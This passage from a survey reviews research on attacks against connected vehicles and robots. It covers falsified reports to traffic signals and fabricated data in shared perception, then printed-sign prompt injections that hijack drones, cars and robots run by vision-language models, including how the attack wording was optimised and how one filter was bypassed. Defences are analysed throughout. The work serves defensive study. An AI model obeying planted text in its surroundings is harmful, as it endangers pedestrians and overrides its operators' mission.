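Planning further ahead nearly removes the problem if every car reports. When only some cars report, it leaves the signal open to a much worse attack, in which an attacker invents a queue. A five-stage planner can postpone cars at the back of a real queue until a later green, and the attack can then delay the same cars again. In the simulation, queues of left-turning cars outgrew their lane and blocked the cars going straight.

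The paper's most dramatic figure comes from one approach in one run, where about 22 per cent of the nearly 600 vehicles that arrived during the jam took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

The attack changes the length and order of the green lights. It does not give conflicting directions a green light at the same time, and the signal hardware still enforces the minimum and maximum times. The attack therefore directly causes congestion rather than collisions, although a blocked road can delay an ambulance, as the stalled robotaxis did in San Francisco.

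Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had studied the junction and knew the signal's control logic. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal*, Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) considered an attacker who doesn't know the control logic. This attacker builds a model that imitates the signal's decisions and uses it to choose which false reports to send.

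### Detecting false reports

Misbehaviour detection software looks for false messages from vehicles with valid credentials. The simplest version checks whether a car's reports agree with each other. If a car reports a speed of 15 metres per second and sends ten messages a second, its reported position should change by about 1.5 metres between messages, so a jump of 200 metres is clearly wrong.

Some false reports are much harder to catch this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) describes VeReMi, a public collection of simulated messages for testing detectors. Some cars in it broadcast random positions or speeds, while others add a fixed offset to their true position. A car with a fixed offset may appear to be in the next lane, but its reported movements are perfectly consistent. Other cars send correct data late. At 15 metres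 per second, a one-second delay puts a car's reported position 15 metres behind its true position.

Receivers need a second source of information to detect false messages that are internally consistent. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes two approaches. F2MD combines checks inside each vehicle with reports to a central misbehaviour authority. MISO-V uses observations from neighbouring cars to detect ghost vehicles, which exist only in false messages. But researchers usually test detectors on recorded messages, which can show how many attacks a detector catches but not whether it catches them before a car brakes in response.

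I-SIG's only information about each connected car came from that car's own messages. Chen and colleagues suggest checking those messages against the vehicle detectors that many cities have already buried at the stop line, or against added cameras. A stop-line detector can show that an invented car never arrived, but only after the light has waited for it. A camera that covers the approach could show this earlier. Shen, Wan and colleagues developed the idea in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, which combines roadside sensors with rules that normal traffic should obey.

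### Adding and erasing objects in another car's view

A false position report gives the wrong location only for the car that sends it, or at most creates a queue behind a traffic signal. In shared perception, an attacker can send false data about anything on the road.

Cars can share raw LiDAR points or a list of boxes around the objects they have detected. Most recent designs share an intermediate form called a feature map, which is a grid of numbers that a neural network calculates from the points. The receiving car merges this data with its own and then decides what is on the road.

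Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, attacked all three. They assumed that the attacker controlled one participating car and could not break the encryption or alter anyone else's messages. Zhang and colleagues concluded in their survey of sensor attacks that faking a nearby object through a car's own LiDAR is difficult, but here the attacker needs no laser and just sends data that already contains the object.

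To add a fake car to raw LiDAR data, the software calculates where the attacker's laser beams would have hit the car and replaces the real points with the calculated ones. Erasing a real car is harder because honest vehicles still send points from its surface. When the researchers replaced the car's points with bare road, the car disappeared only about 5 per cent of the time. Covering it with points from an odd shape that the detector did not recognise as a vehicle worked much more often. For feature maps, the researchers used the detection network to work out which numbers to change.

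The table shows the percentage of 300 simulated scenarios in which each attack succeeded.

| Data that cars share | Inventing a vehicle | Erasing a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw LiDAR points | 86.0 | 87.3 |
| Feature maps | 90.0 | 99.3 |
| Object boxes | 98.7 | 0.3 |

When cars share bounding boxes for the objects they detect, an attacker can invent an object just by sending an extra box. Erasing a real object almost never works, because any uncompromised car that detects it will send its own box. Sharing boxes therefore protects well against attacks that hide cars, but it loses some of the accuracy that makes shared perception attractive.

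The team counted a fake vehicle as a success if its detected box overlapped the intended position at all, so some of the fake vehicles were well out of place. The attacks were fast enough for real use because LiDAR produces about ten scans a second, and the software prepared each false scan from the previous one in less than a tenth of a second.

### Tests with real cars

The road tests used three cars fitted with LiDAR at Mcity, a mock town for vehicle testing at the University of Michigan. The team recorded eight five-second scenes and applied the attacks to the recordings afterwards.

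In one scene, a car was turning right on a green light. In the attack using shared LiDAR points, the attacker was too far away to place a fake obstacle directly in front of the car, so the team created a fake vehicle whose path would cross the turn. Although the fake vehicle appeared in only 76 per cent of the scans, Baidu's Apollo software still stopped to give way.

In another scene, a parked car was about to join a road while a second car approached from behind. The attack hid the approaching car for the first 45 of 50 scans. When the car reappeared in the last five, Apollo could not avoid it and reported a collision. Within the limits of a recording, these results show that the false data reaches the planner and changes its decisions.

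### Comparing free and occupied space

In the proposed defence, CAD, each car sends its sensor data with a map that marks every part of the road as free, occupied or unknown. If the merged data contains a vehicle where an honest car's map shows free road, the vehicle is probably fake. If an honest car's map marks a space as occupied but the merged data shows nothing there, an attacker may have erased an object.

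An attacker can also send a false map. But the receiving car always gives its own map priority over those it receives, so false data is exposed if it contradicts what the car's sensors detect.

According to the paper's abstract, CAD detected 91.5 per cent of attacks, with false alarms in under 3 per cent of cases. The detailed results are lower, at 81 to 84 per cent for the four attacks on LiDAR points and feature maps. CAD did worse on smaller objects, and its false-alarm rate was about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians than for vehicles.

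On the Mcity recordings, warnings came an average of 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. A car travelling at 12 metres per second covers 18 metres in that time. It needs about 12 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², so it could avoid a crash if it reacted within half a second. At 20 metres per second, it would have 30 metres but need 33 to stop, even if it braked immediately.

The defence works only if at least one honest car can see the place. Suppose each honest connected car nearby has a 30 per cent chance of seeing behind a parked lorry. The chance that at least one can see there is 30 per cent with one such car and 76 per cent (1 − 0.7⁴) with four. Even if one honest car can see the space, the receiving car may have one report that it is free and another that it is occupied, with no majority.

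In the simulated data, maps from honest cars covered 95.6 per cent of the area within 30 metres of the victim. Each scene had three to five connected cars, far more than a driver would meet on most roads while the technology is new.

### Small shifts in 2026

CAD also has to ignore small disagreements, because two cars never measure an object's position exactly the same. The attack in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) exploits this tolerance. It shifts the reported position of a real car by up to half a metre instead of inventing a car.

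CAD's threshold in the tests was about 2.7 square metres of conflicting space. An invented car takes up roughly 10 square metres, well above that. Shifting the reported position of a 4-metre-long car half a metre sideways puts only 2 square metres of it on road that other cars report as free. CAD caught between 5 and 13 per cent of these attacks, and several other published defences caught at most 9 per cent.

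As with RoboTack, small shifts led to larger errors in tracking and prediction. The tracking error reached about 1.4 metres, and the predicted path was then off by 3 to 5 metres. A car staying in its lane could seem to be cutting in.

In simulated traffic, the false prediction brought the other car within 3 metres of the victim in 19 to 50 per cent of scenarios, depending on the perception system and on what the attacker knew about the prediction software. The researchers treated that distance as close enough for emergency braking. On recordings from real vehicles, the rate was 7 to 11 per cent, or three to five scenarios out of about 45. The abstract's "up to 50%" therefore applies only to the simulated data.

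The team also ran complete simulations in which the attacked car could react. The car braked unnecessarily in 9 of 12 cases. In 4 of another 10, the attack made an approaching car seem to move away, which increased the risk of a collision. With so few cases, these results mainly show that the attack can work from start to finish.

Their own defence checks only objects close enough to affect the car's next manoeuvre, and compares the data each participant sent about them. It caught 58 to 84 per cent of the attacks in simulated traffic and about half on real recordings, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If a car checked one object ten times a second, that rate would mean a false alarm every two seconds. The defence reduces false alarms by skipping objects for which the car's own sensor readings match the shared data.

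Other researchers have tried to identify which participants to trust. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, describes a method called ROBOSAC, in which a car merges data from random groups of cars and looks for a group whose results match what it sees itself. In the tests of small shifts, ROBOSAC detected no more than 5 per cent, because the shifted car still looked plausible. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) proposes a defence for a car that cannot assume any other vehicle is honest.

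A car could also rely on its own sensors for whatever it can see clearly, and use shared data only for hidden places. That would prevent most of the small shifts, which work on nearby, visible cars. An attacker could still invent objects in the blind spots, but these false objects tend to be further away, which gives the car more time to check. In a typical example from an earlier attack of this kind, the nearest one was more than 20 metres from the victim.

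### How widely these systems are in use

By 2018, I-SIG was in use at real junctions at the two test sites, and Chen and colleagues reported that it was also being installed in Tampa, Florida, under a federal pilot programme that also covered New York. Their report doesn't show how many signals use it today, or whether it still plans only two stages ahead.

Shared perception was at an earlier stage. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues listed road trials in Germany, France, Japan and the United States. According to the 2026 study, investment by companies including Huawei, Bosch and Qualcomm is driving deployment, but the study tested the attack on research datasets and in simulation, not on a commercial service.

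The slow spread of the radios makes these systems less secure as well as less useful. The US transport department estimated that it would take 25 to 30 years after a mandate for 95 per cent of vehicles to have them. Until then, a signal system like I-SIG has to estimate the positions of cars without radios, and a car that receives a false report of an object may have no equipped car nearby to send it correct data.

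## Signs that give instructions to robots and cars run by vision-language models

If a vision-language model chooses a car's actions, an attacker may need only a printed sign to change them, whereas sending false messages to a connected car takes a radio and valid credentials. These models take images and text as input and answer in text. Engineers can give one the images from a car's cameras, ask what the car should do next, and turn the answer into a driving command. They hope the model's general knowledge will help in rare situations that a driving system's training did not cover.

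A vision-language model that can read road signs can also read a sign put up by an attacker. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes signs that changed the decisions of systems run by these models in three tasks.

### Three tasks and two models

In the landing task, a drone that needs to make an emergency landing photographs two rooftops, one empty and one crowded, and the model picks the safer one. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof. In the tracking task, police send a drone to find a patrol car. A detector picks out the cars in view, and the model decides which one fits the description. The attacker puts police lettering on an ordinary car.

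The driving task uses DriveLM, a research system that gives a model six camera images and a series of questions about the scene. The model then outputs an action, such as braking or turning left. The attacker's sign carries an instruction to drive on or turn when the car should stop, for example because people are crossing.

The researchers ran each task with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5 8B, an open model. They used simulator images for the drones and photographs of real streets for the car, and added the signs digitally. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, on images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

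| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Tracking | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Driving | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |

InternVL seems harder to fool, but it also made more mistakes without an attack. In the driving task it chose the attacker's action a third of the time with no sign present, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable on new images because it is better at recognising text. If so, making a model better at reading could also make it easier to hijack.

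Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The paper's introduction and UC Santa Cruz's article *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) give a success rate of up to 95.5 per cent for tracking, but the highest average in the paper's main results is 92.5 per cent. For landing, the article gives 68.1 per cent and the paper's introduction gives 72.8 per cent.

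Most of these tests recorded only the model's answer, but for the landing task the team also ran a simulation in which the drone flew and landed. Without a sign, the drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. When the debris-covered roof had a sign saying it was safe to land there, the drone landed on it in 92 per cent of runs.

### How the researchers chose the words and colours

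The team assumed that the attacker knows the drone's or car's task and the written instructions its makers give the model, and can test signs on the same model beforehand. A second language model suggested short phrases. The researchers tested each phrase on a set of images and gave the results to the second model so that it could improve its suggestions. An automated search then tried combinations of phrases and colours, focusing on those that worked most often.

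They scored each sign on many images at once, because an attacker cannot know exactly where the camera will be. For landing with GPT-4o, signs designed for a single view succeeded 84.4 per cent of the time on that view but only 48.4 per cent on new images. Signs designed for many views succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time on those views and 71.4 per cent on new images. Signs also have to be short. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025), another study of text left in a robot's surroundings, notes that a long instruction may not fit on the available wall.

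Wording mattered more than colour. In the landing task with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 6.3 per cent of the time with a poorly chosen phrase in carefully chosen colours, and 25.5 per cent with well-chosen phrases in plain colours. Choosing both carefully raised the rate to 72.8 per cent. In the tracking task, colour made much less difference, raising GPT-4o's rate from 86.5 to 92 per cent.

Nobody has a good explanation for the effect of colour. Legibility is unlikely to fully explain it, because although poorly chosen colours can make text unreadable, the plain signs had strong contrast. Alvaro Cardenas, who co-led the study, told the university that the team was still trying to understand why the models' answers varied.

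Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also led the driving system to turn left across a crossing in use. The model can process several languages, so translating an instruction doesn't necessarily make it less effective, and an attacker could choose a language that few bystanders read. The team gives only single examples, without a success rate for each language.

### A printed sign and a small robot car

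For the physical trial, the researchers put a second robot vehicle directly in front of a small robot car, so that the right decision was to stop. They attached a printed sign to the second vehicle or placed one beside it. They took photographs with the car's camera from different positions and in different lighting, and counted how often the model chose to drive on.

GPT-4o made that choice in 4.3 per cent of cases without a sign, 87.8 per cent with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5 per cent with the sign beside it. The figures for InternVL were 17.4, 54.3 and 42.1 per cent. The paper's headline claim of at least 87 per cent in the real world therefore applies only to GPT-4o. According to UC Santa Cruz, the signs also overrode the car's navigation in the corridors of a university building. That is good evidence that printed signs work under real lighting and when seen through a real camera,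 though a corridor has far fewer distractions than a street.

### Reading a sign correctly and still getting it wrong

A sticker that fools an object detector corrupts its recognition, for example by making it label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. In the robot car trial, GPT-4o's recognition was fine. Its written reasoning included the vehicle in front, an accurate quotation of the sign and the risk that moving forward could cause a collision, but it then took the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

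Signs can misdirect these robots and cars because language models cannot reliably tell data from instructions, according to *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026). The model processes the maker's instructions and the words in the camera image together, and nothing reliably marks which words it should obey. Sharper cameras or better object detection would not fix this. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this weakness a prompt injection.

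Burbano and colleagues also tried a wordless pattern on the landing task, using a different model, LLaVA. The pattern succeeded 10 per cent of the time when it covered 5.5 per cent of the image, and 40 per cent of the time when it covered 64 per cent. These results are only loosely comparable with those for the signs because the models differed, but a pattern covering most of the camera's view would be impractical anyway.

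Printed words can also make a robot misidentify objects. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed stickers around a simulated household robot that bore the name of the object it was looking for. The robot's image classifier then gave that name to the wrong object. Its software stored the false label in a map of the room and kept it after the sticker was out of view, and the robot could then pick up and deliver the wrong object.

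The sticker worked in 67.8 per cent of 59 trials. The researchers ran 1,199 trials, but the robot often failed without a sticker, so these 59 were the only ones in which they could clearly blame a failure on it. They had also replaced the robot's usual method of labelling objects, which printed words don't affect, with one that is vulnerable to them and that other robots use.

Although the CHAI study's title refers to commands, only one of its three tasks uses an instruction, a sign telling a car to proceed. The other two use false claims about the world, in the form of police lettering on a civilian car and a notice that a roof is safe. A robot that ignored every command in its surroundings could still be misled by these claims.

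### Would an obstacle check still stop the car?

In the robot car trial, the model alone decided whether to drive or stop. A separate system that braked for any solid object ahead, regardless of the model's output, would probably have prevented a collision. Burbano and colleagues did not test their signs against such a system.

Such a check can stop the car in the shortest distance when the car starts from rest. Suppose a sign causes a car waiting at a crossing to accelerate at 2 m/s². After one second the car has moved 1 metre and is travelling at 2 m/s, so braking at 6 m/s² stops it within another 33 centimetres. A pedestrian 3 metres away would be safe even if the check took a full second to react. A car already travelling at 12 m/s needs 12 metres to stop at the same braking rate, so a sign that makes it turn across oncoming traffic leaves much less room to avoid a collision.

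The check does not stop a wrong decision that involves no obstacle, such as a car turning the wrong way into an empty one-way street or a police drone following the wrong vehicle at a safe distance.

### Do cars on the road work this way?

Signs that give instructions probably can't hijack production cars yet. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, quotes an unnamed source at a self-driving company who said no production car relied solely on a vision-language model. Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, told Ismail the attack would matter only if one model handled all the sensing and control, and said its own system combines several models with separate safety rules. Both companies have a commercial reason to be reassuring, but their accounts fit the modular designs of systems such as Baidu's Apollo.

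Mobileye describes a majority vote in which LiDAR settles any disagreement between camera and radar about whether to brake. That would help against a sign telling a car to drive at a pedestrian. It may not help against a sign directing a car to take a wrong turn, since radar and LiDAR cannot read a sign or judge whether it is genuine. Mobileye also gives less weight to a new sign if other cars haven't followed it, but this could apply to a genuine roadworks sign that has just gone up as well as to a fake one.

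The study used models from 2024 without extra training for driving. Burbano and colleagues doubt that such training would remove the weakness unless it included examples of attacks, but they left testing this for later work. Their success rates therefore apply to research systems built on general-purpose models, and nobody has shown how often a sign would change the behaviour of a commercial robotaxi.

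### Models that output movements directly

Some robots are run by vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction, such as a request to move a cup, and output the movements of the robot's arm without first writing an answer. Many attacks on these models have used patterns instead of words, and have made the robot fail at its task without making it perform a specific action.

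Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, placed a sphere with a computed surface pattern in the robot's view. The sphere reduced the average success rates of two models, Pi0 and RDT, by 31.2 to 39.9 per cent in simulation and on real robots. In complex scenes the robots hardly ever succeeded. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) combines disturbances to the image and the instruction, and reports failure rates above 60 per cent.

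An attacker may not need to know which model a robot uses. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) computed patches that disrupt how a model matches images to its user's instructions. The patches substantially increased failures in simulation, though the attack required no knowledge of the model's design or the type of robot arm. The team also proposed a defence that reduced their effect.

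*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a single printed patch that disrupts the handling of whichever object the attacker places it with, so the attacker can change the target by moving the patch. The attack also applies to models that both choose movements and predict how the scene will change.

Most of these figures count failed tasks, such as a robot failing to pick up a cup, rather than collisions or injuries. The evidence from physical robots is also uneven. A survey, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), lists one attack on the sensors of vision-language-action models as tested both in simulation and on a real robot, but lists a prompt injection against navigation systems as tested only in simulation.

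Models that output only movements are harder to supervise in one respect, because they produce no written plan to check. DriveLM produces an answer such as "turn left", which another program can check before the car moves. Without such an answer, the program has to predict what each movement will do, as a detector did for motor commands on the RAVEN II surgical robot.

### Warning the model and filtering the text

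A simple defence is to tell the model to ignore instructions that appear in images. In *Extended to Reality*, Li and Chen (2026) tested this and several other defences against text written on whiteboards, posters and similar objects. They asked models to describe a scene and counted an attack as successful if the text changed the description, for example by making a model call an office a library. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded in virtual scenes.

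| Defence | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 65.1 |
| Telling the model to ignore instructions in the image | 48.6 | 43.4 |
| Telling it to find and disregard planted instructions first | 43.3 | 40.7 |
| Looking for floating text or oddly placed objects | 41.6 | 39.3 |
| Checking that the object looks consistent from several views | 50.9 | 50.4 |

All four defences helped, but about 40% of attacks still succeeded against the best of them. The two that check the object's appearance are limited because a real whiteboard on a real wall looks normal from every angle.

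Li and Chen also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to output a code word whenever an image contained instructions. The model missed every attack and raised a false alarm on 13.9 per cent of clean images. The sign was misleading the same model that was checking for it, so the planted text may have overridden the check as well.

Attacks using physical objects in real rooms and streets succeeded 52.3 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 55.8 per cent against GPT-4o mini when no defence was in place. The 216 test images included altered copies of the original photographs. A wrong description also does not necessarily cause a wrong movement, although a robot might plan its next action from it.

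Another approach is to filter text before it reaches the model, but the filter has to cover every route. In *RIPA* (2026), a simulated wheeled robot received text from its camera and microphone, along with a written summary of its LiDAR readings. The filter checked only the camera and microphone text. The LiDAR summary went straight into the model's standing instructions, so an attacker who could falsify the LiDAR data bypassed the filter.

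Filtering out all text from the scene would be safer but would defeat the purpose of using these models. Burbano and colleagues note that self-driving cars already struggle when road workers direct traffic with signs, a situation where reading unexpected text is useful.

### Separating commands from observations

An attack on one robot can also affect others controlled by the same model. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) studied simulated kitchen robots controlled by GPT-4o mini. One request to the model contained every robot's observations, and the model chose an action for each robot. A false notice that the researchers added to one robot's observations could affect the other robots too. The attacks included breaking a mug that the robots needed for their task.

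The attacks succeeded less often when a separate request was made for each robot, but some still worked because the targeted robot's request mixed its task with the false notice. The researchers inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it, so they treat their success rates as upper limits.

A stricter method takes the decision about what is allowed away from the model. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, have the operator digitally sign a mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places and times. The software labels each piece of information with its source. Text from a camera can tell the model about the surroundings, but it cannot change the destination. The robot then follows a simple rule:

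carry out an action only if it is within the signed mission and physically safe

A safety check is not enough by itself. Chepuri and Srivastava wrote 11 unauthorised actions that were meant to pass one because they were physically harmless, such as delivering a package to the wrong room. The safety check accepted all 11. The combined system rejected them all and accepted seven legitimate actions.

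The researchers then gave two models false instructions, presented as if read from signs or heard as speech. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The system blocked all 109 unauthorised actions. That perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the system compared each action with a list of authorised ones and the attacks were meant to produce actions outside that list. In an early run, it accepted a wrong action because the mission had left out a condition about the battery. The tests involved no robot or physical simulator.

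A signed mission would not protect the drone in the CHAI study from the false police lettering. The drone would still be authorised to follow the patrol car, and it is supposed to use its camera to identify that car.

The method also suits a delivery robot better than a car. If a notice says that a nursing station has closed, a hospital robot can wait while its operator signs a new mission. A car on a public road has to respond to roadworks signs and road workers that nobody listed in advance. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the vehicle itself must judge whether an instruction fits its surroundings and mission. If a sign told a car to proceed, the car would have to check for people in its way before considering the sign.

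## Designing for attacks and faults together

Most of the defences described so far protect against one kind of attack, such as a spoofed satellite signal or a forged message. But an attack can coincide with bad weather, a badly tuned planner or an inattentive operator. Detecting an attack also does not by itself bring the machine to safety. Designers have to plan for these combinations and decide how the machine should move once part of it is no longer reliable.

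### Why multiplying probabilities misleads

Engineers often estimate how often two failures will coincide by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose a car has two sources of position, a satellite receiver and a LiDAR locator, and each is unreliable 1 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons. Both are then unreliable at the same time 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 9 seconds a day, which a designer might accept.

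An attacker who can falsify only the satellite position has to wait until the LiDAR locator is unreliable, which happens for about 14 minutes a day. The FusionRipper study showed that an attacker can recognise such a period from outside the car by watching how it drifts. Falsifying the LiDAR position as well removes the need to wait.

Ordinary failures can also coincide, as when fog affects cameras and LiDAR together. Safety engineers already look for such common causes, but an attacker can create one that no fault would produce. Adding sensors may not help much. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that extra sensors protect against random attacks but not against an attacker who knows a particular sensor and targets it.

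### Working back from an unsafe action

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way of finding hazards without first assigning probabilities to failures. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed it in 2004, according to *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017). Young and Leveson later extended it to security as STPA-Sec.

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw the system as control loops, identify unsafe control actions, and work out what could lead to each one (*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, 2020). A control action, such as a command to brake, can be unsafe because the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it too long or too briefly.

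One unsafe action is braking hard when the road is clear. The hazard is that the car slows faster than the driver behind can, and the loss is an injury. If both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a gap of 30 metres to avoid a collision. If the car in front brakes at only 3 m/s², about 7 metres is enough.

The analysts then look around the control loop for causes. Each of the five below can arise by accident or through an attack.

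| What goes wrong | By accident | Through an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Perception reports an obstacle that does not exist | Stray reflection | Laser pulses or false shared data |
| The car places a real obstacle in the wrong lane | Poor satellite reception | Satellite spoofing |
| The planner treats a harmless object as blocking the lane | Box fallen from a lorry | Box left there on purpose |
| The brakes receive a command the planner did not send | Software bug | Forged message |
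| A justified command arrives after the obstacle has gone | Overloaded processor | Intruder delaying messages |

A simple requirement would forbid the car from braking hard unless two independent sensors report the obstacle. That would prevent some false stops but create the opposite unsafe action, failing to brake for a pedestrian whom only one sensor has detected. A better requirement accounts for the safety margin. At 12 metres per second, a car can brake at 3 m/s² for a doubtful obstacle 60 metres away, which would stop it in 24 metres, while it waits for a second sensor to confirm the obstacle. If the obstacle is 15 metres away, the car has to brake hard at once.

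An attacker who can fake a close obstacle will still make the car brake hard. But Zhang and colleagues think very close objects are hard to fake with a laser, so the requirement rules out the easier attack, which is faking an object farther away. The requirement applies only to the first two rows of the table. A forged brake command never passes through the planner, so the brake unit needs its own check.

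STPA-Sec relies on analysts to think of the causes and doesn't show how likely each one is. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) describes a comparison on autonomous vehicles in which STPA-Sec was strong on social and organisational factors, while another method, CHASSIS, concentrated on information flows and what an attacker might do. The 2020 data-flow extension is meant to fill that gap in STPA-Sec, and its designers tested it on a digital car key. Analysts have less experience with cars in which one neural network does all the driving. *UniSTPA* (2025) reports that existing STPA studies have mostly analysed separate modules of conventional driving systems.

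### What each standard covers

Four documents cover most of what is involved in designing road vehicles for both attacks and faults. The first three are voluntary international standards, and the fourth is a legal requirement in countries that apply it.

| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems | Systems that work as designed but perform badly |
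| ISO 21448 | Hazards from sensors or software that are inadequate for a situation, and from foreseeable misuse | Deliberate attacks |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Managing cybersecurity risk throughout a vehicle's life | How a car should drive after detecting an attack |
| UN Regulation 155 | Official approval of a manufacturer's security management and of each type of vehicle | Fixed limits on how well the defences must perform |

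The main gap is between the standards, which treat malfunctions, performance limits and attacks separately. Suppose rain makes LiDAR matching unreliable while an attacker following the car spoofs its satellite signals. ISO 21448 covers the rain and ISO/SAE 21434 covers the spoofing, and nothing has malfunctioned in the sense of ISO 26262. The safety team might accept the effect of rain because the satellite receiver is a backup, and the security team might accept the risk of spoofing because the LiDAR is a backup. Each decision looks reasonable alone, but when rain and spoofing coincide, neither backup is reliable. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires safety and security teams to communicate, which helps only if they compare assumptions like these.

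UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) comes closest to requiring this comparison. A manufacturer must assess the risks to a vehicle's individual elements and to their interactions with each other and with outside systems, and must keep the assessment current. Authorities check documents and test sample vehicles, focusing on the risks rated highest. They certify the manufacturer's security management for no more than three years at a time.

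The regulation leaves much to judgement. Manufacturers have to deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe", but it is unclear whether the 18 months Volkswagen took to start updating the ID.4 would qualify. The regulation defines cyber security as protection against threats to electrical or electronic components. A satellite spoofer feeds false signals to such a component, but a manufacturer could argue that a cardboard box or a printed sign does not threaten one, even if somebody put it there to stop the car.

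The regulation applies to cars, buses, lorries, trailers and light vehicles such as motorcycles, but not to drones or surgical robots. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, a UN working group was reviewing possible amendments in September 2026. These concerned administrative matters, such as vehicles built in several stages and separate approval of components, rather than how a vehicle should behave under attack.

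### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. The forum put the same requirements into two separate agreements, so their legal status is more complicated than many reports suggest by calling them adopted.

The new rules are to become UN Regulation No. 185 under a 1958 agreement by which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The UN still called them a draft when it notified member countries on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries object, so it cannot apply before the end of January 2027. An official told AFP that he expected it to enter into force that month, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

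The other version, which Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies as Global Technical Regulation No. 26, comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. The regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, but can decline if it gives a reason.

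According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on audited safety management, a written safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. This approach is better suited to attacks, because a manufacturer could design a car to pass a fixed list of tests and attackers could try something else. But its effectiveness depends heavily on how closely authorities question the safety case. A safety case that assumes failures are independent could look thorough and still omit a spoofing attack that happens in the rain.

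### Rating how difficult an attack is

ISO/SAE 21434 lets manufacturers rate the feasibility of an attack by what the attacker would need. The example scale in its annex gives an attack more points the more time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low.

The ratings below are for a hypothetical intrusion. The second column assumes that AI software does much of the work of finding and exploiting the flaw.

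| Requirement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the car | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 28, very low | 9, high |

AI makes attacks more feasible almost entirely by reducing the time they take. AI systems have become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so feasibility ratings that assume months of expert work are probably out of date for some intrusions. The size of the change is uncertain for vehicles, because success at breaking into ordinary computers doesn't show how much time an attacker would save on a brake controller with unfamiliar hardware and little public documentation. A useful test would compare how long proficient people take to break into the same control unit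 with and without AI.

AI helps less with attacks that depend on physical access or precise equipment. It could help an attacker calculate which laser pulses to send, but the attacker would still have to aim the laser at a moving car.

Time ratings can also fall without AI. The first team to break into a car may need a year, but if they publish working attack software, the next attacker may need only an afternoon. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to check whether their defences still work against new threats, so they should not rely on a rating from the design stage for the life of the vehicle.

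### Keeping a simple controller in reserve

Designers cannot test every situation that a complex driving system will meet. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex design, in which a complex controller normally drives and a much simpler one, which engineers can verify thoroughly, is ready to take over. A small decision program switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could no longer recover.

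Suppose the simple controller can only brake in a straight line, at 6 m/s². From 12 m/s, it needs 12 metres to stop the car. If the decision program runs ten times a second, it also has to allow for the worst thing the complex controller could do before the next check. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second would carry the car 1.2 metres and raise its stopping distance to 12.4 metres, so the program has to switch to the simple controller when an obstacle is about 13.6 metres away.

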